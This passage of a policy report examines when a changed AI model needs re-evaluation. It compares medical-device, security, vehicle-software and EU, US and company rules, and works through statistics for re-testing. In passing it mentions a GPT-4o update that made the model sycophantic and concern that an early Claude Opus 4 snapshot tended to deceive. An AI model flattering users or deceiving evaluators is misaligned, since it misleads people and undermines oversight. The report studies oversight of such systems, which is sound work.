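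An identifier called the RXSWIN links software to its approval. The X stands for the number of the relevant UN regulation, so software relevant to steering approval under Regulation No. 79 has an R79SWIN. One identifier can cover software spread over several of the car's computers. The carmaker must change the identifier when a software modification leads to an extended or new approval, but not for every bug fix. For each identifier, the carmaker keeps a register of the software versions before and after every relevant update, with data for checking that the files are intact.

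The German authority first approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which can take over driving in motorway traffic while the driver looks away from the road, for speeds up to 60 km/h. In December 2024 it approved a new version for up to 95 km/h, which Mercedes also offered to owners of cars already equipped with the system. The increase needed approval because the maximum speed was part of what the authority had approved, whereas an update to the car's music player would not have needed it.

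An inspector can read the identifier through a standard connection in the car. If the carmaker does not store identifiers in the vehicle, it has to declare the relevant software versions to the authority. In either case, a reading that differs from the approved one means that something relevant has changed. The inspector needs the carmaker's register to find out what changed.

### Who decides that a change is small

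The four schemes differ most in how much they trust the maker's own judgement.

| Scheme | Who decides that a change is small | Evidence the maker keeps | How an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's rules for devices | The maker, within the limits of any approved plan | A reasoned comparison with the last cleared device, or results under the plan's protocol | FDA's database and public summary, then the device's labelling |
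| Common Criteria | The certification body | An impact analysis report covering every change | The public list of certified and maintained versions |
| FIPS 140-3 | The validation programme, though the maker can vouch for untested environments | Test results for the named module version | The public certificate, compared with the installed version and operating system |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | The carmaker, under a process the authority has approved | A record of each update and a register for each identifier | The identifier read from the car |

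Common Criteria gives makers the least freedom, and its customers are the most likely to have to wait for a patch to be approved. FDA and the vehicle authorities let makers move faster, but depend on them to recognise an important change. FDA reduces that dependence when it approves a plan, because the maker must commit to its acceptance criteria before it knows the results. A company under pressure to release an update will find it harder to lower a limit that FDA already has on file than to convince itself that a change isn't "significant".

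All four rely on record-keeping as a fallback. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), the companion to the software guidance, now refers makers to newer quality rules based on the international standard ISO 13485. FDA considers the new requirements substantially similar to the old ones, so makers must still document a change they decide not to submit. Under a similar rule, the engineer who replaced the invented Larch model's safety filter in June would have had to record why the change was small, and someone could have read that explanation later.

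### Where the comparison with general-purpose models fails

A change control plan could work quite well for some parts of an AI product. Larch's developer could have agreed in March that any replacement filter must not let more attacks succeed than the old one did, measured with the same prompts and enough attempts for a reliable comparison. The cheaper June filter would then have passed or failed by a rule written before anyone knew how much money the filter would save.

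This approach would work much less well for the model's weights, because Fibresolve has only one job. Imvaria can measure how often its software is right about one disease, and if an update keeps those figures steady, most of what matters about the software is unchanged. No short list of figures can show the same for a general-purpose model that writes software, gives medical advice and talks to lonely people. For example, a plan that used OpenAI's release tests as its acceptance criteria would have allowed the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic.

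The FDA's distinction between a new use and a new version is also hard to apply to general-purpose models. Selling Fibresolve for a second disease is clearly a change of intended use. But customers find new uses for a general-purpose model every day without the developer changing anything, and evaluators may not have considered some of those uses. In slides on medical devices that use generative AI, the FDA suggests that it may require special controls, such as a plan for monitoring performance after release. Monitoring makes sense when testing before release can't cover everything, but it finds problems only after customers have encountered them.

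Security certification depends on engineers being able to draw a boundary around the part that matters for security. OpenSSL's customers can update the library around a validated module because the module performs the same calculations whatever surrounds it. Earlier experiments showed that a language model's refusals, however, can change with its system prompt, its reasoning setting or the numerical precision of its weights. A neural network has hardly any clear boundaries between its parts, and the FDA warns that even in ordinary software, a change is more likely to have unexpected effects when such boundaries are missing.

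The vehicle rules would be hard to apply to AI for the same reason. A carmaker can usually tell that a new music player will not affect the brakes. If an AI developer gave Larch one identifier for its resistance to cyber misuse and another for the quality of its medical advice, the developer would probably have to change both after three weeks of further training, because it could not show that either property was unaffected. The identifiers would still be useful for changes outside the weights, and they would be more informative than OpenAI's system fingerprints, which change constantly, because an RXSWIN changes only when an approval does.

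An inspector with access to the car can also compare its software with the carmaker's register, but a customer of a hosted model would have to rely on the provider's statement that the identifier was correct.

FDA usually requires no new submission for a change that only returns a device to its cleared specification. This exemption transfers to AI better than FDA's others because an AI developer can return to an earlier version more exactly than most manufacturers can, by restoring the same file of weights. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, earlier evaluations of the restored model became relevant again, provided that the prompts, filters and serving software were also restored.

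## When AI laws and company policies require a new assessment

A developer that restores an earlier version of its model can argue that the model doesn't need to be assessed again. Most updates introduce a new version, and whether that version needs a new assessment depends on the law that covers the product or on the developer's own policy. The European Union has the most detailed rules. They set strict requirements for what must follow a large change, but they usually let the company that made the change decide whether it was large.

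### The EU test for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to complete a conformity assessment before selling them. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants and AI safety components in medical devices. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The assessment shows that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy. The provider must complete a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the system stays with its current user.

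Under the EU AI Act, a change to a system already on the market is a substantial modification if it was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed. Retraining is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a substantial modification. The definition appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

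The Act's preamble sets a lower threshold for reassessment. Under *Recital 128*, on the European Commission's website, a provider should treat a system as new whenever a change "may affect" its compliance, for example a new operating system or software architecture. A provider often can't tell whether a change to an AI system has affected compliance until it repeats the tests, and under the recital that uncertainty is itself a reason to reassess. But recitals only help courts interpret a law and cannot override its articles, so a provider could defend the narrower reading.

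### How the test applies to a hiring tool

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer later uses it to judge employees for promotion, gives it their performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. If these changes were not planned for in the original assessment, they are likely to be a substantial modification because they add a new purpose, new data and new functions.

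Smaller changes are harder to classify:

- The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies, without changing the software.
- It retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts performance between demographic groups.
- It adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly changes the system's accuracy.

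Schnurr concludes that whether replacing a model with its successor requires a new assessment depends on whether the original assessment anticipated the update, or whether the Act's exception for systems that keep learning applies. There is a good argument that an unplanned replacement would usually qualify as a substantial modification, since accuracy is one of the Act's requirements. Facchini's repeated fairness audits are another reason for caution about such replacements.

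The company that makes the change may also become responsible for the assessment. Under the Act, a customer can become the new provider of a system if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or starts using a general-purpose one for a high-risk task. For example, a company that builds a tool to send CVs to a chatbot and return a ranked shortlist becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. An earlier evaluation of the chatbot may be useful evidence, but it does not replace the conformity assessment of the hiring tool.

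The boundary is less clear when a company gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant and someone in HR uses it to compare candidates. Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers of high-risk systems. The substantial-modification test also fits these products poorly, because it compares a changed system with an assessed one, and a general-purpose assistant usually has had no conformity assessment. Agentic features add to the problem because the assistant may begin to contribute to high-risk decisions that nobody deliberately assigned to it.

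An old assessment can also fail when the system it covers has not changed. For example, a hospital might use one AI system to estimate each patient's risk before surgery, and other systems that use that score to advise on anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds on the ward. The maker of the first system recalibrates it on newer patient data, as its change plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The scores now mean something different from what they meant when the other systems were validated, so the ward alarms may work less well. This may not count as a substantial modification of any of the systems, and the Act does not clearly make anyone responsible for reassessing the combination.

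CERRE, the Brussels research centre that published Schnurr's paper, received support or input for the series from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would all benefit from a narrow definition of substantial modification. The ambiguities are real, though, and in June 2026 the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, was still preparing guidelines on the term.

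### Changes planned in advance

The Act has an exception that resembles the FDA's change control plans for medical devices. If a high-risk system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider determined in advance are not substantial modifications. At the first assessment, the provider must describe these changes in the technical documentation, along with the technical measures that will keep the system compliant, and include test reports that cover the planned changes.

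This exception mentions only systems that keep learning. A provider that retrains its model by hand every year could instead rely on the general definition, which excludes changes foreseen or planned in the first assessment. It is uncertain how specific the plan must be. A provider that writes "We will replace the language model from time to time" has in some sense foreseen a replacement, but has given no evidence that the replacement will comply. A plan that listed the tests and minimum results for each new model would be much easier to defend.

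Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad assessment costs more at the start but spares the provider and its customers repeated assessments later. Providers have more freedom in this choice than under the FDA's rules, because for most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act they carry out the first assessment themselves and don't need anyone outside to approve the plan.

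### When an outside body is involved

Notified bodies are independent organisations that national authorities have designated to carry out conformity assessments. For seven of the eight high-risk areas listed in Annex III of the Act, including employment, education and critical infrastructure, providers follow a procedure called internal control. The provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation, and no notified body takes part. A hiring tool needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, but the vendor may perform both the original assessment and the new one.

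Biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces or emotions, are the exception. A provider can still choose internal control if it has fully applied the official European standards or the Commission's equivalent specifications. Otherwise, it must use a notified body. When police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

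Once a notified body has certified a system's technical documentation, the provider must inform the body of any planned change that "could affect" compliance or the intended purpose. The body then decides whether the change needs a complete new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. This procedure is close to the Common Criteria one for security products and has the same weakness, since it relies on the provider to recognise which changes to report. The body also audits the provider's quality management periodically and may test certified systems again during those audits.

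These certificates are valid for up to four years for the uses in Annex III and up to five for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. The provider can extend a certificate only after a reassessment. A system assessed by internal control has no such certificate, so its original assessment has no expiry date and can remain in use indefinitely if the provider never acknowledges a substantial modification.

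AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure in the relevant product law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, makes clear that manufacturers need a notified body only if the product law requires one, not merely because a product contains high-risk AI. The amendments also made the AI Office responsible for certain third-party assessments before release, mainly where the same company develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. The Commission must delegate these assessments to notified bodies.

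The amendments add a list of codes for the kinds of AI that a notified body may assess, with one for generative AI and another for emerging technologies, including agents. The codes work much like an accreditation scope, so a body designated for systems that process text data would not automatically be allowed to certify an agent.

### Start dates and older systems

These duties for high-risk systems will start on December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on August 2, 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these dates are fixed, whether or not the technical standards are ready.

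Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the Act only if their designs change significantly afterwards. According to Legal 500, providers must judge this separately for each type and model. A vendor could therefore keep a hiring tool from 2026 outside the high-risk rules by leaving its design unchanged, which gives it a reason to avoid large improvements or describe them as small. Systems intended for public authorities lose this protection on August 2, 2030, whether or not they have changed.

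### General-purpose models: the same model or a new one

The Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models underneath these systems. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission explains that a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the first stage of training. Any later development by the same provider, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. In the invented Larch case, the March checkpoint, the April release and any later fine-tuned versions would legally be one model. Larch 2 would be a new model if it came from a new pre-training run.

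This definition is much broader than the one an evaluator needs. It saves a developer from redoing all its paperwork after every week of training, but a test of "the model" in this sense could have been run on a checkpoint that behaves quite differently from the current release.

The guidelines have a different rule for changes by other companies. A business that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modification would have to use more than 10²⁵, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning requires. If the business cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of a threshold from the guidelines or the Act. A business that becomes a provider in this way has duties only for its own modification.

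Computing power is a poor guide to whether an evaluation still applies, although it is easier to measure than behaviour. The fine-tuning experiments described earlier changed models' safety with small amounts of training that would fall far below the threshold. Abraham and Bucknall add that the threshold mainly addresses fine-tuning and leaves out many changes to the surrounding system, such as new filters or routing rules.

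One proposal bases the triggers on what has changed in the product. A large shift in capabilities or refusals would require a full re-evaluation, while a measurable drift in answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation. If a component such as the system prompt changed, the provider would have to disclose it within a set time. The numbers in the proposal are illustrative, and a developer could keep its scores steady on the chosen prompts while the model changed elsewhere. The proposal would still have applied to Larch's filter change in June, which the computing threshold does not cover.

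### What the Code of Practice requires

Developers of the most capable models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and its provider must then evaluate the model and reduce those risks. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta declined. The Act's duties bind all four companies, and according to Legal 500 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026.

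Before releasing such a model, a signatory carries out a full risk assessment and gives the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. It must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The code's examples include further training, new tools, more computation for each answer, a serious incident, and better testing methods that cast doubt on the earlier results. If the signatory is making the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

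Unlike the test for high-risk systems, this rule covers cases in which people learn more about a model that hasn't changed. For example, if METR had corrected its estimate for GPT-5.4 upwards instead of downwards, the developer might have had to update its report.

The code also requires signatories to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one is due within a month, or the model meets the code's test of being "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

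Outside evaluation is part of the full assessment. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, with two main exceptions. One applies when the developer has searched early and properly but found no suitable evaluator. The other applies when the model is similarly safe or safer than a reference model that has already been through the process. For a given risk, a developer can use this second exception if:

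- the reference model completed the full assessment, its risks were acceptable, and the developer knows enough about how it was built;
- the developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference on suitable quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences;
- the developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk.

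### Larch 2 under the code

Suppose Larch's developer has signed the code, Larch exceeds the computing threshold, and Larch 2 comes from a new pre-training run. Larch 2 is then a new model and needs its own assessment and report before its September release. The developer would like to use Larch as the reference to avoid bringing back outside evaluators.

The March report is not enough to make Larch a reference model, because it covered only cyber misuse and only an early checkpoint. The developer would need to have completed the whole process for Larch. Suppose it did so in April. If the quick benchmarks show that Larch 2 is clearly better at writing attack software, Larch 2 fails the test for cyber risk, and outside evaluators must assess that risk again.

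The result for biological risk could be different. If Larch 2 scores the same as Larch and has the same tools, the developer may be able to use the exception. But if the April assessment relied on the old safety filter and Larch 2 uses the cheaper one from June, the safeguards are no longer equivalent. The developer would have to show that the new filter does not increase the risk, or accept another outside evaluation.

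If Larch 2 were instead a further-trained version of Larch, the guidelines would treat both as one model. The developer would need a new assessment only if the training materially undermined its earlier explanation of why the risks were acceptable. A clear gain in cyber capability would probably do so. Even if the gain were small, a new model would need a Model Report, but an updated one might not.

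The similarity test is sensible for a smaller or weaker successor, but it relies on the developer knowing how the models differ. OpenAI lacked that knowledge when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The code also leaves the depth of outside testing partly open. Charnock and colleagues note that it requires "appropriate" access for evaluators without explaining what that means in practice. They suggest that their lowest level of access matches what the code calls "best practice". A returning evaluator might therefore be able to do little more than send prompts.

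### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which they used outside evaluators, though they could comply by reporting that they used none.

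SB 53 leaves the meaning of "substantially modified" largely to the developer. Each of the larger companies must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides that a modification is large enough to require a new report. This has an advantage over a private judgement, because outsiders can read the test and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if the company breaks its framework, but the company can still write a lenient test.

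Developers must publish a transparency report for each model and maintain a framework for the company as a whole. Larger developers must review their frameworks at least once a year, even if they have released nothing. The company would need a new report for Larch 2 in September because Larch 2 is a new model. It would have needed one in June only if its framework counted a replacement filter as a substantial modification.

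New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments in 2026 made it similar to SB 53. Both require company-wide frameworks and reports on new or substantially modified models, but neither requires a new outside evaluation for each release. California's newer laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, also do not specify when a new audit is required.

### A calendar rule in New York City

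Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, regardless of how much the tool has changed. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects or gives high scores to people of different sexes and racial or ethnic groups, but the law sets no pass mark.

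If the vendor in Schnurr's example replaced the tool's language model in February, a New York retailer could still rely on the January audit until the following January. An employer whose tool had not changed would have to pay for another audit on the same date. Facchini's results suggest that a year can also be too long for a hosted model. But the rule requires a new independent audit even when nobody reports a change.

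### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and has no legal force. Signatories pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but the accord doesn't tie that work to a particular model or release. A company could reasonably claim to keep the pledge by having its internal controls audited once a year, or by having every new model tested. Customers therefore can't infer from a company's signature that anyone has tested the version they use.

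### Developers' own triggers

Frontier developers first used numerical rules to decide when to retest. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods). It also called for tests every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. In 2024 Anthropic changed the three-month interval to six months of accumulated improvements. OpenAI's original framework called for tests after every doubling of effective compute, and Google DeepMind initially aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

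These rules were easy to state, but outsiders could rarely check them because developers keep their training details secret. They also measured what went into a model instead of how it behaved. All three companies have since moved towards judgements about capability and risk:

- Anthropic's policy of February 2026 centres on Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. When it releases a significantly more capable model in between, it explains how the model affects the latest report's conclusions. It requires outside review of these reports only in some circumstances.
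- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, covers systems that substantially advance the frontier of capability, and smaller updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. It also covers changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model if they make the earlier reports on its capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applicable. OpenAI decides when to seek outside tests.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in the version of September 2025, uses early-warning tests. The company sets alert thresholds below the level of dangerous capability, so that a model should trigger an alert before it reaches that level. Google DeepMind decides how often to run them and whether to involve outsiders.

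OpenAI's wording is the closest to change impact analysis in aviation, because its test is whether the old evidence still applies. It could also cover Larch's June filter change, if the earlier safeguards report relied on the old filter. Anthropic's regular reports are better for detecting gradual change, though a version could be released just after one report and retired before the next. Google DeepMind's approach works only if the tests are frequent enough that a model can't go from below the alert threshold to a dangerous level between two tests.

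Most developers repeat tests for major releases. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers they examined document a substantial re-evaluation for these releases, and six publish safety comparisons between versions. Google's report on Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, gives the changes in refusals and other safety measures since Gemini 3 Pro. For smaller releases, developers have more often relied on earlier evaluations.

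### Claude Opus 4.1: an update below the threshold

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, less than three months after Opus 4, and published its system card as an addendum to the one for Opus 4. Anthropic concluded that the new model was not "notably more capable" under the policy then in force, since it had reached neither the fourfold increase nor six months of accumulated improvements. The policy therefore did not require another comprehensive assessment. Anthropic kept Opus 4's level of safeguards and voluntarily ran automated tests to check that its earlier conclusions still held.

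This was a reasonable way to handle a small update. The earlier assessment had already led to strict safeguards, so the main danger was that Opus 4.1 had become capable enough to need even stricter ones. The automated tests could give some warning of that, but they were less suited to finding a new tendency to deceive, which had been Apollo's concern about the early snapshot of Opus 4.

Outside organisations, including METR, tested Opus 4.1 after its release. METR measured how long a task the model could complete. That measures capability and did not repeat Apollo's assessment of scheming, so it could not establish whether the findings about Opus 4's behaviour also applied to Opus 4.1. Anthropic's policy did not require either organisation to assess the new version.

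### The triggers compared

| Regime | What triggers a new assessment or report | Who decides | Must an outside party return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, internal control (from December 2027) | A substantial modification | The provider | No |
| EU AI Act, Annex III system certified by a notified body (from December 2027) | A change that could affect compliance or purpose, or expiry after at most four years | The notified body, once the provider reports the change | Yes |
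| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products (from August 2028) | A substantial modification, or expiry of any certificate after at most five years | Depends on the product law | Only if the product law requires it |
| EU Code of Practice | A new model, or grounds to doubt that the risks are still acceptable; otherwise usually every six months for the most capable models | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision | Usually for a full assessment, unless the model is similarly safe or safer or no qualified evaluator is available |
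| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (the latter from January 2027) | A new or substantially modified frontier model | The developer; in California, larger companies must publish their test | No |
| New York City Local Law 144 | A year since the last bias audit | The calendar | Yes |
| White House accord | No specific event in the pledge on outside auditors | The signatories | No legal duty |
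| Anthropic's policy | Three to six months since the last Risk Report, or a significantly more capable model | Anthropic | Only in some circumstances |
| OpenAI's policy (April 2025) | A substantial gain in capability, or a change that makes earlier reports inapplicable | OpenAI | No |
| Google DeepMind's policy (September 2025) | The company's schedule of early-warning tests | Google DeepMind | No |

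## Deciding what to re-test and when a sign-off lapses

Laws and company policies may determine when someone must re-evaluate a changed model, but most don't specify which tests to repeat. Repeating every test after every update would cost too much, particularly when the tests need human experts, but without any re-testing, customers would be relying on a report about a system they no longer use.

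### From a change to a list of tests

An evaluator can work out what to re-test in four steps. The first two belong in the original report, because an evaluator who writes them before the model changes can't tailor them to the answer the developer wants.

1. State the claim, with a limit. For the invented model Larch, the claim might be that with the safety filter on, at most 5% of attempts to get attack software succeed. The March result was 3 in 200, or 1.5%. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as about 4.3%, which is still under the limit.
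2. List the components on which each piece of evidence depends. The 3 in 200 result depends on the weights, the filter, the system prompt and the settings. The 60 in 200 result, measured without the filter, depends on everything in that list except the filter.
3. Describe the change, including which component the developer altered, how, and what else that component affects.
4. For each piece of evidence, decide whether to keep it, ask a person to review it, repeat the test or void the result.

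Working through the evidence piece by piece avoids having to accept or reject a whole report.

### The Evidence Validity Register

*R-BED*, the evaluation framework mentioned in the first section, builds these steps into a record called the Evidence Validity Register. As well as the configuration, test conditions and dependencies behind each piece of evidence, the register lists the claim it supports, an owner and a review date. Each dependency is critical, relevant or peripheral. When a component changes, this rating and the size of the change give a default response:

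| Dependency on the changed component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

Evidence marked for a retest can support an existing approval until a stated deadline, but not a new decision. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim that relied on it becomes "unresolved", which means it may still be true but no longer counts as established.

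If a record lists no dependencies, any change larger than a patch requires a retest, so an evaluator can't protect a result by leaving the list blank. An approval can't outlast the expiry date of any evidence it relies on. The register shows that a decision about an approval is due, but only the person with authority over that approval can end it.

The paper illustrates the register with an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. One control on the company's server blocks refunds above a limit, and another stops the agent from looking up other customers' accounts. Four pieces of evidence respond to four changes as follows:

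| Change | Test of blocking large refunds | Monitoring drill | Test of keeping accounts separate | Drill on speed of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch to the system prompt | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Minor change to the account control | Keep | Keep | Retest | Keep |
| Minor model update | Retest | Keep | Review | Keep |
| Major model change | Invalid | Review | Retest | Keep |

Only the major model change returns a claim, the one about large refunds, to "unresolved". The company would save a good deal of work compared with repeating all four tests each time.

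The example is synthetic, and nobody has validated the method. The paper reports no measurements from a real system, and it reconstructed the list of dependencies to reproduce a table it had published earlier. It leaves seven hypotheses for others to test, including whether teams could keep such records at an acceptable cost.

The example also shows how much the required response to a change depends on the ratings. The claim is that the server blocks large refunds whatever the model does, yet the evaluator rated the evidence for it as critically dependent on the model. A peripheral rating would have been defensible because the control is outside the model, and a major model change would then have required only a review.

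The size of a change is also a matter of judgement. Anthropic's instruction telling Claude Code to write less lowered quality, though it might have looked like a patch. It is safer to classify a change by what it could affect than by the length of the edit. Further training can alter almost any behaviour, so the register saves the most work when the change is to something outside the model.

### Which results can carry over

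Reynolds uses the term "projectibility" for whether evidence about observed cases justifies a conclusion about particular cases that nobody has observed. Before joining an old result to a new claim, an evaluator compares five things:

| What must match | March report | Claim about the September product |
|---|---|---|
| Object evaluated | The March checkpoint | Larch 2 |
| Population of cases | The evaluator's attack prompts | Whatever attackers try in September |
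| Conditions | The old filter, or no filter | Larch 2's filter and settings |
| Outcome | Working attack software | The same |
| Period | March | September onwards |

If two versions match only in outcome, each difference between them needs its own evidence, such as a test showing that the new filter works as well as the old one. A shared product name isn't evidence of continuity.

Reynolds illustrates this with an invented law firm that tests an AI research assistant. The firm will tolerate serious defects in at most 3% of memos after lawyer review. For one type of request, it finds one defect in 200 memos. The upper limit on the true rate is 2.35%, so the evidence supports the claim that the rate is within the firm's limit. When the firm adds irrelevant cases to the assistant's search results, it finds two defects in 200. The upper limit rises to 3.11%, and the claim is unresolved. A claim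 about a later build is also unresolved, however well the current build performed, until the firm samples the later build's work. The firm could approve the assistant on condition that nobody changes its components, or that a specified update triggers a new test.

Combining two sound results can still produce a wrong prediction. In March, Larch's filter cut successful attacks by 95%, from 60 in 200 to 3 in 200. Suppose 120 of 200 attempts succeed against Larch 2 with no filter. Applying the same 95% cut predicts six successes with the old filter on, but that could be far too low, because Larch 2 might write attack software in a style the filter doesn't recognise. The only good way to find out how many would succeed is to test Larch 2 and the filter together.

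A direct test of this kind replaces the argument from the old evidence. It is often less work too, since showing that every difference is harmless may take more effort than running 200 automated attempts.

Evaluators should also keep the result of each attempt, not just the total, because individual results can change substantially while the total barely changes. Reynolds cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to test questions. Across 32 comparisons, the median change in a model's overall score was less than one percentage point, while scores on individual questions changed by nearly seven points on average.

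### What a clean result rules out

If an evaluator runs 60 independent trials and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, the upper end of a two-sided 95% confidence interval. A system that fails 6% of the time would pass all 60 trials about one time in 40.

For a one-sided 95% limit, the evaluator asks what failure rate would produce a clean result only 5% of the time. With *n* clean trials, the answer is:

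upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Ruling out a failure rate of 10% takes 29 trials with no failures, ruling out 1% takes 299, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. Any failure raises the number of trials needed. An evaluator who plans to allow one failure and still rule out a 1% rate needs 473 trials.

These limits matter because people use AI products so often. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of at least one failure in 100 independent uses is 63%.

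The refund example in *R-BED* shows how the result depends on the chosen limit. Before testing, the fictional company set a limit of 10% on the failure rate. After 25 trials with no failures, the upper bound on that rate was 13.7%, so the claim was unresolved. After 60 trials with no failures, the upper bound was 6.0%, which supported the claim. Those 60 trials would have been far too few for a limit of 1%.

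All of these figures hold only if the trials are independent and resemble the use the claim covers. An evaluator who tries 299 rewordings of one jailbreak learns much less than the formula suggests.

### Showing that a new version is no worse

AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview on the same cyber range, which one completed in 3 of 10 attempts and the other in 6 of 10. If the two were equally capable, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.37 by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples).

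This does not show that the checkpoints were equally capable. The results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 percentage points in the success rate to a rise of about 60. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would have needed roughly 40 to 50 attempts per checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Developers often make this mistake in their own favor. They test an update a few times, find no significant difference and announce that safety is unchanged, but a small enough test will almost never find a difference.

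Non-inferiority testing avoids the problem by requiring the developer to show that any decline in the new version's performance is acceptably small. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest acceptable decline. The evaluator then assumes that the new version is worse by at least that margin, and passes it only if the data make that assumption implausible. Imvaria used this method to compare two versions of Fibresolve, with a margin of ten percentage points.

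Smaller margins need far more trials. Suppose both versions fail 2% of the time and the margin is one point. The evaluator accepts a 5% chance of wrongly passing a version that is a full point worse, and wants an 80% chance of passing one that is just as good. The usual approximation for the number of independent trials per version is:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

Here *p* is the failure rate, *m* is the margin, and 1.645 and 0.842 come from the 5% and 80% figures. With *p* = 0.02 and *m* = 0.01, *n* is about 2,400. Halving *m* to 0.005 raises *n* to about 9,700.

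By the same formula, the smallest margin the evaluator could use for the March test of Larch is about three points, given 200 attempts per version and a failure rate of 1.5%. A new filter could therefore pass even if it let through twice as many attacks as the old one.

Running both versions on the same prompts can cut the number of trials considerably. If outcomes differed on only 1% of the prompts, about 620 prompts would be enough for the one-point margin. That is practical for an automated test, but rarely for one where biologists judge each answer.

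The evaluator has to choose the margin by judgment, because statistics can't determine it. One extra failure in 100 might be acceptable in formatting documents but not in refusing to help with weapons. The evaluator should set the margin before the test, when nobody yet knows which value would let the model pass.

### How small allowances add up

The developer can use the margin again with every update. If each version may be up to one percentage point worse than its predecessor, ten updates can raise the failure rate from 2% to 12% without any of them breaking the rule. Most versions that were a full point worse would fail the statistical test, but smaller increases pass more often and still add up. If the test used enough trials, an increase of 0.9 points would pass nearly every time.

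Each version must therefore also be compared with the one the evaluator originally approved. If the margin against that version is one point, the total permitted decline stays at one point however many updates follow. FDA's comparison with the last cleared device works the same way. *R-BED* does not solve this problem, because its register treats each patch separately, but the paper suggests that organisations set their own limit on accumulated changes.

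For this comparison, the evaluator has to test the old version again, since its old scores may come from different testing software. The developer therefore has to preserve the old weights, filter and prompts and let the evaluator keep using them.

Repeated testing is also a problem because it gives worse versions more chances to pass by luck. A version that is a full point worse than the original has a 5% chance of passing. If a developer submitted ten such versions and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one passing would be about 40%. An evaluator should therefore report how many versions failed before one passed.

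### Four ways for a sign-off to end

A sign-off can end on a fixed date, after a particular event, when monitoring finds a problem, or when the evaluator withdraws it.

| How it ends | What it deals with well | Main weakness | The Larch case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | Gradual or unreported change, including new methods of attack | Nothing happens before the date | A six-month limit would end in September, three months after the filter change |
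| Triggering event | Known changes, such as a new model or filter | Someone has to notice the event and report it | The June change would end the claim about the filtered product |
| Failed monitoring | Changes in behaviour that nobody reported | It covers only what the monitor measures | Monthly attacks might reveal a much weaker filter |
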